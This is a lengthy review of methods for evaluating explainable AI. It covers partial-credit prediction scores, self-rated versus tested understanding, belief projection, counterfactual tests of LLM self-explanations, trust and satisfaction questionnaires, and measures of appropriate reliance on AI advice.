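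At three decisions, the participants with both explanations made the worst predictions and those with none made the best. At one of these, people without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health, while people with both explanations tried to take everything they had seen into account. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The explanations that gave people the best general account of the agent could make it harder to predict a particular move, so a study that measured only people's general accounts or only their predictions would have been misleading.

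### How wrong is a wrong prediction?

The scoring could have been part of the problem with the 4-Towers predictions, because it counted each one as either right or wrong. At the first decision, the agent valued its four options at 31, −28, −284 and −313 points. A participant who predicted the second option was much closer to the agent's valuation than one who predicted the fourth, but both scored zero.

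Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, propose several ways to give partial credit. The most precise is Loss in Value, which uses the agent's own estimates:

Loss in Value = agent's value for its chosen action − agent's value for the action the user predicted

A correct prediction has a loss of zero. At the first 4-Towers decision, predicting the second option gives a loss of 59 points, while predicting the fourth gives a loss of 344. If the agent rates two actions equally and picks one arbitrarily, a user who predicted the other also has a loss of zero. A simpler alternative, Loss in Rank, counts how many places the predicted action is below the chosen one in the agent's ranking.

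Partial credit matters more when there are many options. Koujalgi and colleagues had 86 people predict four moves by an AI playing a version of tic-tac-toe on a board of 36 squares. Ten people got the first move right, three the second, three the third and 80 the fourth. Such extreme scores make differences between groups hard to detect. On the second move, 62 percent of participants chose the same wrong square, and right-or-wrong scoring gave them no credit even though it was among the agent's four top-ranked choices.

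Koujalgi and colleagues reanalyzed the 4-Towers predictions with the new measures, Loss in Value and Loss in Rank, and found no significant differences between the four conditions on either. In their own experiment, the new measures showed one significant difference, on one of the four moves, where right-or-wrong scoring had shown none. With so many comparisons, this difference could easily be due to chance.

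A later experiment supports Loss in Value more strongly. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025), in *Loss in Value*, had 69 people with no background in AI watch an agent play a similar game and predict 17 of its moves. The developers' original explanations were shown to 34 of them, and the other 35 saw a version revised to suit a wider range of problem-solving styles. The two groups appeared to differ on only one move under right-or-wrong scoring, but differed visibly on six under Loss in Value.

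The participants' comments suggest that the cause was the revised version's list of the agent's five best options at its previous move. More than a third of the people who had the list wrote that it was useful. On three of the six moves, the game was continuing in the same direction, so an option from the old list was a good prediction. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game and made the list obsolete, but people still picked from it. An average over all 17 moves could have hidden this difference, because the gains and losses would partly cancel out.

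Loss in Value also showed differences between users. On one move, the revised explanations disadvantaged mainly people who were cautious with technology, less confident or inclined to gather all the information first, while others did well with either version. Across the experiment, women's predictions were significantly closer to the agent's choices than men's, a difference that right-or-wrong scoring did not detect. The results for single moves are less certain, because Hamid and colleagues identified the six moves by looking at plots. Across 17 moves and several kinds of user, some visible differences would appear by chance.

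The method requires an agent that assigns a value to every option, or at least to the option the user predicts, so it does not work for a system that outputs only its final choice. Losses are also difficult to compare between systems, because one agent's values may be in points and another's in chances of winning.

### Why people misjudge their own understanding

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) distinguishes subjective understanding, how well people think they have understood, from objective understanding, what they have actually understood. The two can differ because people do not know what they have missed. Asking users whether they understand the system would be much easier than testing them, but it would measure only their subjective understanding.

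In the experiment with colored overlays on curves, Baer and colleagues also asked participants whether they understood how the AI worked. With fully correct overlays, 59 percent agreed. With overlays that were only 55 percent correct, 37 percent still agreed, although that group's predictions were close to chance. The five questionnaire items correlated strongly with each other (r = 0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with the accuracy of predictions (r = 0.24 at most). More questions of the same kind would therefore have made the ratings more consistent, but not a better measure of what people knew.

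People are overconfident partly because they judge an explanation by the part they can follow. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants found an explanation easy when they understood what it stated, even if they did badly on questions about what it left out. Psychologists have also found that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems until they have to explain them, an effect called the "illusion of explanatory depth". *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) applies this to XAI and warns that more explanation may make a system feel more trustworthy without improving anyone's understanding. Teach-back can correct the illusion because users discover gaps in their understanding when they try to explain the system.

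Users can also rate their own understanding too low. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants gave the same rating before and after they saw explanations, but told the researchers that their understanding had improved. The explanations had made them aware of how much more there was to know, so they judged themselves by a higher standard. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes a study in which showing users the model's inner workings improved their tested understanding but did not significantly change their perceived understanding.

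People can overrate or underrate their own understanding, so researchers cannot correct the ratings by subtracting a fixed amount. The ratings are still worth collecting alongside a test, because users who wrongly believe they understand a system are probably less likely to check its output.

### Predicting an AI by assuming it thinks like you

Users can predict an AI system's output correctly without understanding the system. For example, someone shown a photograph of a barn can predict that an accurate image classifier will label it "barn" without knowing anything about how the classifier works. Psychologists call it belief projection when people assume that the AI will reach the same conclusion they would.

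*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment designed to detect belief projection. Participants saw a photograph and two possible labels, and predicted which label the AI had chosen, without receiving feedback. The researchers chose twice as many photographs that the AI had mislabeled as ones it had labeled correctly. A person who recognized every picture and assumed that the AI did too would predict all of its correct answers and none of its errors, for a score of 33 percent.

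The 76 people who saw no explanations came fairly close to this pattern. They predicted 85 percent of the AI's correct answers but only 33 percent of its errors. Another 66 people saw saliency maps and example photographs, which the researchers had selected by simulating what a learner would infer from them. When the AI labeled a barn "flagpole", for example, the saliency map showed that the AI had focused on the weathervane. The people who saw these explanations predicted more of the errors but slightly fewer of the correct answers.

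The overall result depends on how often the AI is wrong in the test. The last column below applies the same two success rates to an imaginary test in which the AI is right 90 percent of the time.

| Group | AI's correct answers predicted | AI's errors predicted | Overall score in the experiment | Overall score if the AI were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85% | 33% | 50% | 80% |
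| Maps and examples | 79% | 44% | 55% | 75% |

The explanations appear helpful in the experiment and harmful in the imaginary test, even though people's success rate for predicting each kind of answer is the same in both. People might behave differently if they saw fewer errors, so the last column is only an illustration. But a prediction task with mostly correct answers will give higher scores to people who assume the AI would answer as they do, and may give a lower score to an explanation that helps people anticipate mistakes. Researchers can guard against this by reporting success rates separately for the AI's correct and incorrect answers. They can also record what each participant would have answered and look at the cases where the AI disagreed.

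*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes that people first project their own beliefs onto an AI, then revise that expectation when an explanation conflicts with it. An explanation should therefore help most where the AI differs from the user. The cherry example from Ms. Pac-Man fits the theory. People who saw only the screen expected the AI to have the same goals as a human player, and the saliency maps corrected some of them.

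*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) distinguishes two forms of projection in a mathematical model. People may expect an AI to behave like humans in general, or to share their own preferences. A cautious investor who makes the first mistake would expect an AI adviser to take about as much risk as most people do, while one who makes the second would expect it to be cautious. Researchers can tell the two apart only if they know each participant's preferences.

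### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its own answers fluently, so relying on how convincing an explanation sounds is especially risky. Researchers increasingly evaluate these explanations with counterfactual predictions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it says they do not, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

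*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual two-phase procedure. A predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the model's answer to it. The predictor then repeats the task with the model's explanation, and the difference in accuracy measures how much the explanation helped.

The predictor can be a person. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. The accuracy gain was about 5 percent of the possible improvement, and some of it may have come from having a second look at the question. Explanations sometimes made predictions worse. One participant read that mail carriers'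 work was less dangerous than certain other jobs and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

The type of question affected participants' accuracy far more than the explanation did. Without explanations, participants correctly predicted 82 percent of the answers when the researchers had only changed a word such as "all" to "some", but 36 percent when the researchers had reversed an assumption behind the question. Explanations changed accuracy by between minus two and plus six percentage points. Two teams that wrote their follow-up questions differently could therefore report very different accuracy for the same model and explanations.

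Many studies use other language models as predictors because they are cheaper and faster than people. When Hong and Roth tried this, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model by about 30 points and a stronger one by about 15, compared with two points for people. On questions that people had also answered, the language model made the same prediction as the person only about 60 percent of the time, not much more than the 50 percent expected if both had guessed at random. Results from model predictors are therefore a poor guide to how much an explanation would help people.

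With that limitation, Mayne and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. They tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differed in at most two characteristics. With the explanations, five other models serving as predictors achieved between 11 and 37 percent of the possible improvement in prediction, depending on which model wrote the explanations. But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

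Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the improvement fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 percent, and the drops for other model families were similar or smaller. A model's own explanations do therefore seem to contain some information about it that another model's explanations lack. But most of the benefit apparently comes from any plausible justification of the answer, so a high score does not show that a model has described its own reasoning.

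Explanations have been less helpful for open-ended prompts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behavior and mistakes in response to such prompts. For both models it studied, the explanations did not help any of five predictor models. After the models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones. The new explanations made confident, specific claims about what would change the model's behavior, and these were often wrong. Explanations may work unusually well for patient records with a few fixed characteristics, because they only have to identify which characteristics mattered.

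An exact match is useless as a score for longer outputs such as summaries, because a user cannot be expected to predict every word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* suggests checking whether the explanation narrows down the possible outputs, for example to summaries that mention an opening ceremony.

Researchers can also ask users to predict general qualities of the output. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and rated in advance how strongly it would display traits such as empathy. The researchers compared these ratings with measurements of the model's internal activity. For empathy, the two correlated well (r = 0.68), so participants had a fair idea of which instructions would produce a more empathetic chatbot. However, they consistently overestimated how strongly the traits would appear.

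## How are satisfaction and trust measured with questionnaires?

Satisfaction and trust are attitudes, so researchers usually measure them by asking people. The IHMC team that advised DARPA's developers wrote four short questionnaires for XAI studies. Some of the developers used some of these in the later years of the program. *Measures for explainable AI* gives the current wording.

### The four IHMC questionnaires

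| Questionnaire | Who fills it in | When | Answers | Examples of items, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness checklist | Researchers who did not build the system | At any time | Yes or no to seven items | The explanation is detailed enough. It helps me know how to use the tool. |
| Satisfaction scale | Users | After working with the system and its explanations | Five-point agreement with seven items | I know from the explanation how the tool works. The explanation is useful for my goals. |
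| Trust scale | Users | Usually once, after the tasks | Five-point agreement with eight items | I am confident that the tool works well. Its outputs are predictable. I am wary of it. |
| Curiosity checklist | Users | Whenever they ask for an explanation | Tick any of six reasons | I want to know why the AI did not decide differently. The AI surprised me, and I want to know what I missed. |

On the satisfaction and trust scales, strong agreement counts as 5 and strong disagreement as 1, and researchers can average the answers into one score. They first have to reverse the score for the statement about being wary, so that a 5 becomes a 1, because agreeing with that statement indicates less trust.

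The curiosity checklist records why a user wanted an explanation. Older curiosity questionnaires treat curiosity as a personality trait and ask, for example, whether people like discovering new places, which would not help a developer understand why a loan officer wants to know more about a refusal. If many officers tick that the AI surprised them, the developer learns which outputs need explaining, and the researcher can ask what the officers had expected. The IHMC researchers warn that explanations can also suppress curiosity by overwhelming people with details or making them self-conscious about how little they know, so a user who stops asking may not be well informed.

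### Why goodness and satisfaction are separate

The goodness checklist and the satisfaction scale have nearly the same items, and the checklist includes a statement that the explanation is satisfying. They differ in who answers them and what that person has done beforehand. A researcher can check an explanation for clarity and detail without using the system, but only someone who has worked with the system can judge whether the explanation helped with the work.

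The two questionnaires also suit different numbers of explanations. Dodge and Burnett (2020), in *Position: We Can Measure XAI Explanations Better with Templates*, point out that users see few explanations in a session. Participants in the 4-Towers experiment, for example, saw 14 decisions in two hours. But many systems generate thousands of explanations by filling in a template. One such system predicted whether offenders would reoffend and justified each prediction with the number of similar people in its training data who had reoffended. In one example, it predicted that someone would reoffend because 93 of 151 similar people had (61 percent). In another, it made the same prediction although only 2 of 8 similar people had reoffended (25 percent), so the explanation contradicted the prediction.

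A user's satisfaction would depend on which of these cases came up. Researchers can instead assess the template by generating explanations for a set of test cases and counting the contradictions, but they lack good tools for comparing templates. Dodge and Burnett imagine a version that mentions only the similar people who did reoffend. It would never contradict a prediction, and users who did not know that evidence was missing might well prefer it. Dodge and Burnett think most people would call it worse, but they know of no way to measure how much worse.

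### Testing the satisfaction scale

A questionnaire has to be reliable and valid. Reliability here means the items are consistent with one another, so people who agree with one tend to agree with the rest. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the items become more consistent. Values above 0.8 count as good. Validity means the items measure what the researchers intend. A questionnaire can be reliable without being valid, like the self-ratings of understanding in the experiment with colored overlays.

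The IHMC team tested its satisfaction scale at a meeting of DARPA's XAI researchers, where Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 attendees to judge whether each of nine draft items was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Many attendees found an item about irrelevant details confusing, and the team set it aside. The scale had an alpha of 0.86, which is good. Agreement that the items were valid was more modest, averaging 0.60 among computer scientists and 0.43 among people with doctorates on an index from −1 to 1. The second figure is below the 0.50 benchmark the team cites. Most of the attendees were computer scientists, engineers or research managers, and only three identified as psychologists.

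The team then asked eight students and junior researchers at IHMC to rate explanations of familiar technology, such as how cell phones find directions. Experts had written good explanations, and the team had written bad ones that were sparse, partly irrelevant and partly wrong. The raters preferred the good ones, but the difference fell short of statistical significance. The team concluded that the scale was valid, which seems premature because only eight people rated the explanations, and explanations in a real study would rarely differ so much in quality.

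Researchers have since used the scale in several versions. *Tell me more* (2024), a study of a chatbot that explains AI decisions, used only six items and acknowledged that the scale had a different purpose. The 2018 draft included an item on whether the explanation lets users judge when to trust the tool and when not to. The 2023 article leaves this item out, but *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) still includes it in an eight-item version. The omission matters because the item is the only one about appropriate trust, though it records only whether users believe they can tell good outputs from bad ones.

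A high satisfaction rating can also have several causes. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) reports that satisfaction depended mainly on how feasible the suggested change seemed and how trustworthy and complete the explanation seemed, and little on complexity. Because people are more satisfied with explanations they find trustworthy, satisfaction and trust ratings will tend to rise together, so a study that reports both has less independent evidence than it appears to have. According to a review cited in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), satisfaction ratings are more useful when they come from experts, because lay people's satisfaction may not reflect the quality of an explanation.

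### Where the trust items come from

The IHMC researchers assembled their trust scale from older ones. Most of the items come from a questionnaire by Cahour and Forzy, who studied trust in a car's cruise control. The item saying that the tool performs better than a novice comes from a scale for trust in robots, and the item about being wary comes partly from a scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000.

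Some items fit poorly with the goal of appropriate trust. One is the statement that the user can count on the tool to be correct all the time. If a system is right 90 percent of the time, its users should disagree. An explanation that taught them about the system's mistakes could lower their trust score even though it made their trust more appropriate. Another item is about how quickly the tool works, which has little to do with whether its outputs are right.

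On the Jian scale, people rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements are positive, for example that the system is dependable, and five are negative, for example that it is deceptive. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) describes it as by far the most common trust questionnaire in research on people and AI. Jian and colleagues wrote it for automation in general, so researchers often replace "the system" with a phrase such as "the artificial intelligence". This can affect the answers, because people judge technology differently depending on what it is called, but few researchers retest the questionnaire after changing it.

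*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) made a larger change when it adapted a German trust scale to its own topic. One item became a statement that the explanation provides security, whereas the corresponding item on the Jian scale is about the system. A user could reasonably accept one statement and reject the other, for instance if a clear explanation revealed that the system was unsafe. Participants never saw the adapted item because of a technical error, so the study measured trust with one item fewer than planned.

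### Are trust and distrust one attitude or two?

Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust and combined all 12 answers into one score. Other researchers score trust and distrust separately. Researchers can choose between the two approaches using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of items whose answers vary together. If a single attitude explains the answers, people who find a system more dependable should also find it less deceptive, and one group, or factor, will be enough. If the positive items are much more closely related to each other than to the negative ones, two factors will fit better. Exploratory factor analysis is used to find the grouping, while confirmatory factor analysis is used to check how well a proposed grouping fits the data.

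Scharowski and colleagues tested both the Jian scale and the IHMC trust scale in a preregistered experiment, publishing their hypotheses and plans before they collected data. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and kept the answers of 1,485 US residents. Each participant watched one video of a chatbot and one of an automated car, and one of the two systems worked well while the other failed. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crosswalk and did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian. Participants filled in both scales after each video.

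A single-factor model fit the Jian scale poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.887, where 0.95 or more is good. The exploratory analysis suggested separate factors for trust and distrust, so the researchers tested a two-factor model. They also removed "I am wary of the AI", which was related about equally to both factors, and "I am familiar with the AI", which had little in common with the other items. These changes raised the index to 0.961, but the root mean square error of approximation, another measure of fit, was 0.110 when it should have been below 0.06. When the researchers analyzed the answers about each chatbot separately, the two-factor model fit well only for the bad one. They advise against combining trust and distrust into one score and call for more work on the scale.

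The IHMC trust scale did better. A single-factor model had a comparative fit index of 0.986, and its fit was good or nearly good for each of the four videos. Alpha was 0.95. Average trust was 3.55 for the good chatbot and 1.73 for the bad one, and 3.14 for the good car and 1.65 for the bad one. The scores correlated at 0.93 with the trust items of the Jian scale, so the two questionnaires measure almost the same thing. The IHMC scale therefore seems the better choice for a single trust score, but it cannot provide a separate distrust score.

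It is still uncertain whether trust and distrust are separate attitudes. On the Jian scale they correlated at −0.67, so people with more trust usually had less distrust, but there were many exceptions. There is some evidence for a distinction in how each relates to people's feelings. Positive feelings were related more strongly to trust (r = 0.40) than to distrust (r = −0.14), and negative feelings more strongly to distrust (r = 0.46) than to trust (r = −0.32). But all the distrust items are worded negatively, and people sometimes answer negative statements differently whatever the subject, which can produce a second factor by itself. Scharowski and colleagues accept that their experiment cannot settle the question.

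Separate scores for trust and distrust could still be useful. Someone might let a chatbot write poems but check every scientific reference it provides. This person has good reasons for both trust and distrust, but on a single scale they might get the same middling score as a newcomer who has not yet formed an opinion.

The experiment also tested the scales under easy conditions. Participants watched the AI systems without using them, the systems gave no explanations, and the bad ones failed in obvious ways. An explanation would usually change people's view of a system much less than a video of a car that seems about to hit someone would.

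### Newer scales

As chatbots became more conversational, researchers began to measure the emotional side of trust. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024) distinguishes cognitive trust, based on judgments of an AI's competence and reliability, from affective trust, based on emotional responses such as a sense that the AI cares. Participants rate the AI on scales between two opposite words, such as "incompetent" and "competent" or "apathetic" and "empathetic". This format should reduce the bias from people who tend to agree with any statement.

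The team took 33 word pairs from older research on trust and had 151 people use them to rate humans and AIs in short written scenarios. Factor analysis sorted the pairs into two factors, cognitive and affective trust. The team removed six pairs, such as "insincere/sincere", that did not belong clearly enough to one factor, leaving a scale of 18 cognitive and nine affective pairs. Both parts of the scale are highly reliable, with alphas of 0.98 and 0.96, but the two factors correlated at 0.78, so people who trusted an agent in one way usually trusted it in the other.

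Shang and colleagues then used ChatGPT to write replies from two chatbots to a user who felt lonely. The warmer chatbot scored 0.95 points higher on affective trust, but also 0.80 points higher on cognitive trust. This may have been reasonable, since the chatbot's task was to comfort the user. In a later experiment with 168 people, warmth made little difference to overall trust when a chatbot gave people good reasons for cognitive trust, but a large difference when it did not. When a language model explains its answers, a friendly tone might therefore raise trust most where the model is least competent. An evaluator who only asked about trust in general would not find out why the score had risen.

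Other scales divide trust differently. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) presents a scale with four parts: affective trust, trust in competence, trust in benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. Its developers checked that it works similarly across national groups and for men and women, which many studies assume without testing. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tested an 11-item scale by Choung and colleagues that separates human-like trust from trust in how well the AI functions. The researchers considered splitting human-like trust into benevolence and integrity but kept them together because the two correlated at 0.966. In the scale by Shang and colleagues, however, honesty and fairness belong to cognitive trust. If people found a chatbot honest, that would raise its cognitive trust score on Shang's scale but its human-like trust score on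 Choung's. Scores for parts of trust are therefore hard to compare between scales, even when their names suggest a similar division.

Short questions can supplement a long scale. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people looking for health information, measured general trust in AI assistants with 11 items adapted from a scale about legal advice. For each task, it also asked people to rate how comfortable they would feel using a language model and, separately, a traditional search engine. Relative trust was the first rating minus the second, so a 4 for the language model and a 3 for the search engine gave +1. These questions are quick enough to repeat for every task, and subtracting the ratings reduces the effect of people who rate everything highly. But people may also feel comfortable with a tool out of habit.

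### Questions that researchers write themselves

Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, analyzed 82 user studies, most of which involved people with medical training. About 30 of the studies measured trust, 20 of them with fixed-answer questions, and 11 measured satisfaction. Most researchers wrote their own questionnaires, and almost none reused questions from an earlier study. The reviewers suggest that standard questionnaires may be inconvenient because they combine several qualities into one score. Some studies that used them reported only the answers to individual questions.

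When researchers write their own questions, their results are difficult to compare. Suppose doctors at one hospital give an average rating of 4.1 to "I trust the system", and those at another give 3.6 to "I would feel comfortable acting on the system's advice". The first group may trust their system more, or the first statement may be easier to agree with. If a study measures trust with only one question, researchers also can't calculate Cronbach's alpha, and a participant who misreads the question gets a score based entirely on that mistake.

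Few healthcare studies are large enough to test a new questionnaire. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies in the review, 21 had 16 or fewer participants. Scharowski and colleagues planned their sample using a rule of thumb that calls for at least ten responses for each quantity estimated in a factor analysis, and even a short questionnaire has many of these. Researchers who can recruit only a dozen specialists therefore have the most to gain from an already tested questionnaire, but they would still have to assume that it works for doctors as it did for members of the public.

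### One rating at the end

The IHMC researchers have reservations about their own trust scale. Studies have typically measured trust once, after participants finished their tasks, as if it were a fixed quantity. But trust can collapse after an obvious error or too many false alarms, and it can be hard to restore. A final trust score of 3.5 could come from a loan officer who started at 2 and gained confidence as she read the explanations, or from one who started at 5 and lost confidence when the system refused an applicant she knew to be reliable.

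The team suggests repeating a few items during the session, for example after each explanation or block of cases, and giving the full scale halfway through and at the end. Researchers could then see whether trust falls when the AI makes mistakes and recovers when it does well. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues mention only one healthcare study that followed trust from case to case. Repeated questions take participants' time and might make them more watchful than they would be at work.

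The scales also have no passing score. The IHMC researchers describe them as "measures, not metrics", because a metric would include a threshold for what is acceptable. That threshold depends on the use. A surgeon with a 90 percent success rate might be in trouble if the operations are for carpal tunnel syndrome, a common wrist condition, but would seem exceptional in spinal surgery. For trust, the threshold also depends on how often the system is right. An average trust score of 4.5 might be reassuring for a system that rarely makes mistakes, but alarming for one that is wrong a third of the time.

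### What a rating adds to behavior

Researchers can also record whether people follow a system's advice, but Scharowski and colleagues argue that this behavior is not a measure of trust. A loan officer may follow recommendations she distrusts because her manager expects it or because she has no time to check them. The intelligence analyst Gunning met might have rejected a recommendation she believed because she feared being blamed if it was wrong. Ratings can reveal these attitudes, which may affect what people do once they have more time or freedom to choose.

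Ratings are also easier to collect at an early stage. Only two of the 82 healthcare studies examined whether users were willing to hand over control to the system. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues think this is partly because most studies tested a prototype only once, while people come to rely on a system through repeated use. But to find out whether someone's trust is warranted, researchers need to know which outputs the person accepted and which of those were correct.

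## How can behavior show whether a user's trust is warranted?

Users can make two kinds of mistakes when deciding whether to follow an AI's advice. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, as when a loan officer approves a bad loan because the AI recommended it. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as when the officer turns down a good applicant the AI recommended.

### Why more reliance is not the aim

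According to Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, earlier research mostly tried to get people to accept a larger share of AI advice. An officer who accepts all of it can't do better than the AI alone, because she repeats its mistakes, so this goal would be reasonable only if the AI never made any. If she and the AI are good at different applications, they could do better together than either alone, but only if she recognizes which ones to leave to the AI.

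A user can learn when to overrule an AI only if its mistakes follow a pattern she can notice. If the AI mostly fails on self-employed applicants, for example, she can learn to overrule it in those cases. If its mistakes are random, she should always follow the AI if it is more accurate than she is on average, and never follow it if it is less accurate.

In *Measures for explainable AI*, the IHMC team objects to the common idea of "calibrating" trust to one ideal value, because people can have good reasons to trust a system for some tasks and not for others.

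Asking people how much they rely on a system is also a poor substitute for watching them use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance correlated only moderately with how often participants followed the AI's recommendations (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18 percent of the variation in their behavior.

### Answer, advice, answer again

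In the usual experiment, participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice with or without an explanation, and then answer again. The design comes from psychological research on how people use advice from other people. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and in 20 of them participants answered before seeing the advice.

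The answer someone gives before seeing the AI's advice indicates what they would have done without it. If a loan officer approves a loan that the AI also recommended, researchers who see only her final decision can't tell whether the advice affected it.

Three measures describe how strongly advice affects people. The agreement rate needs only the final answers:

Agreement rate = decisions where the final answer matches the advice / all decisions

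The switch rate uses the first answers too:

Switch rate = decisions where the user changes to the AI's answer / decisions where the first answer differed from the AI's

Dividing by all decisions instead would give a lower switch rate for the same behavior, so studies need to state which denominator they used.

For numerical answers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

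Suppose an officer estimates a 20 percent risk that a borrower will default, the AI estimates 40 percent, and she changes her estimate to 35 percent. She has moved 15 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice.

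None of these measures depends on whether the advice was correct. A switch rate of 75 percent could come from an officer who adopts good recommendations and rejects bad ones, or from one who does the reverse. The agreement rate also includes cases where the officer would have given the same answer without the AI. Sixteen of the 22 experiments reported the accuracy of final decisions, but users who blindly follow a good AI can also have high accuracy.

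### Two rates for two kinds of mistake

Schemmer and colleagues propose measuring reliance only where the user's first answer and the advice differ and one of them is correct. They calculate two rates, which they call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In plainer terms, these are a correct-switching rate and a resistance rate:

Correct-switching rate = switches to correct advice / cases where the user was wrong and the AI right

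Resistance rate = correct first answers kept / cases where the user was right and the AI wrong

Ideally, both rates would be 100 percent. The rates leave out cases where the AI confirms the user's first answer, because those cases don't show whether the user relied on the AI, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes. If the user and the AI are both wrong but the user then finds the right answer, Schemmer and colleagues consider this collaboration, not reliance.

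In an invented example of how the rates work, a bank gives an officer 100 past loans and asks her whether each borrower repaid. She answers alone, sees the AI's answer and then gives her final answer. Later, the bank repeats the test with an AI that explains its answers. To keep the comparison simple, the officer's first answers and the AI's advice are each as accurate in the second test as in the first.

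| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | Right: switches to correct advice | 24 | 28 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong: under-reliance | 6 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right: resists wrong advice | 4 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong: over-reliance | 6 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 |

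The officer alone is right in 60 cases and the AI in 80. The measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 78% | 80% |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 96% |
| Switch rate | 75% | 90% |
| Correct-switching rate | 24/30 = 80% | 28/30 = 93% |
| Resistance rate | 4/10 = 40% | 2/10 = 20% |

The explanations made the officer more accurate and more willing to switch to the AI's answer, but no better at choosing when to switch. Her resistance to wrong advice has halved, and she now gives up eight of her ten correct answers where the AI gave a different answer. Someone who switched at random in 75 percent of disagreements would average 75 correct decisions, and someone who did so in 90 percent would average 78. Switching more often would therefore add three correct decisions by itself, but the officer gained only two.

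The two rates also determine whether the officer improves on the AI. She does so only if the correct answers she defends outnumber the correct recommendations she rejects:

resistance rate × cases where only the user was right > (1 − correct-switching rate) × cases where only the AI was right

Without explanations, this compares 4 with 6, so she finishes two points below the AI. With explanations, it compares 2 with 2, so she matches the AI. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. She doesn't meet that standard with either version of the system, although she would have made 90 correct decisions if she had always chosen correctly between her own answer and the AI's.

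### Disagreement about what to count

Researchers have not settled on this approach. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used it and ten took what they call the traditional view, which compares the final answer with the advice and ignores the first answer. The choice makes a large difference. Under the traditional view, 16 of the AI's 20 mistakes (80 percent) in the loan example without explanations count as over-reliance, including the ten where the officer had made the same mistake herself. Schemmer's approach excludes those ten, which leaves 6 out of 10 (60 percent). Under-reliance is 6 out of 80 (7.5 percent) under the traditional view and 6 out of 30 (20 percent) under Schemmer's.

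The remaining two experiments measured whether the AI's influence improved or worsened the decision, an approach that Cabitza and colleagues developed. They call a switch from a wrong answer to correct advice "beneficial over-reliance", whereas Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance. Readers comparing "over-reliance" across studies therefore need to check which definition each one used.

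### What the two rates show in experiments

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures by asking people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which people find very hard. They recruited 200 participants through Prolific and analyzed the answers of 199. Each judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with the AI's advice. For about half the participants, the system also highlighted the words that had influenced it most. In general, the AI judged 86 percent of reviews correctly, but the researchers chose reviews for the experiment so that half its advice was wrong.

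Highlighting raised the correct-switching rate from 29.6 to 38.9 percent, which was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Resistance to wrong advice did not differ significantly, at 71.9 percent without highlighting and 69.5 percent with it. The researchers conclude that participants had not simply become more willing to follow the AI. That seems too strong, because resistance could have fallen by an amount too small for the study to detect. Final accuracy was only 56.3 percent with highlighting and 53.9 percent without, and neither group did significantly better than people had done alone.

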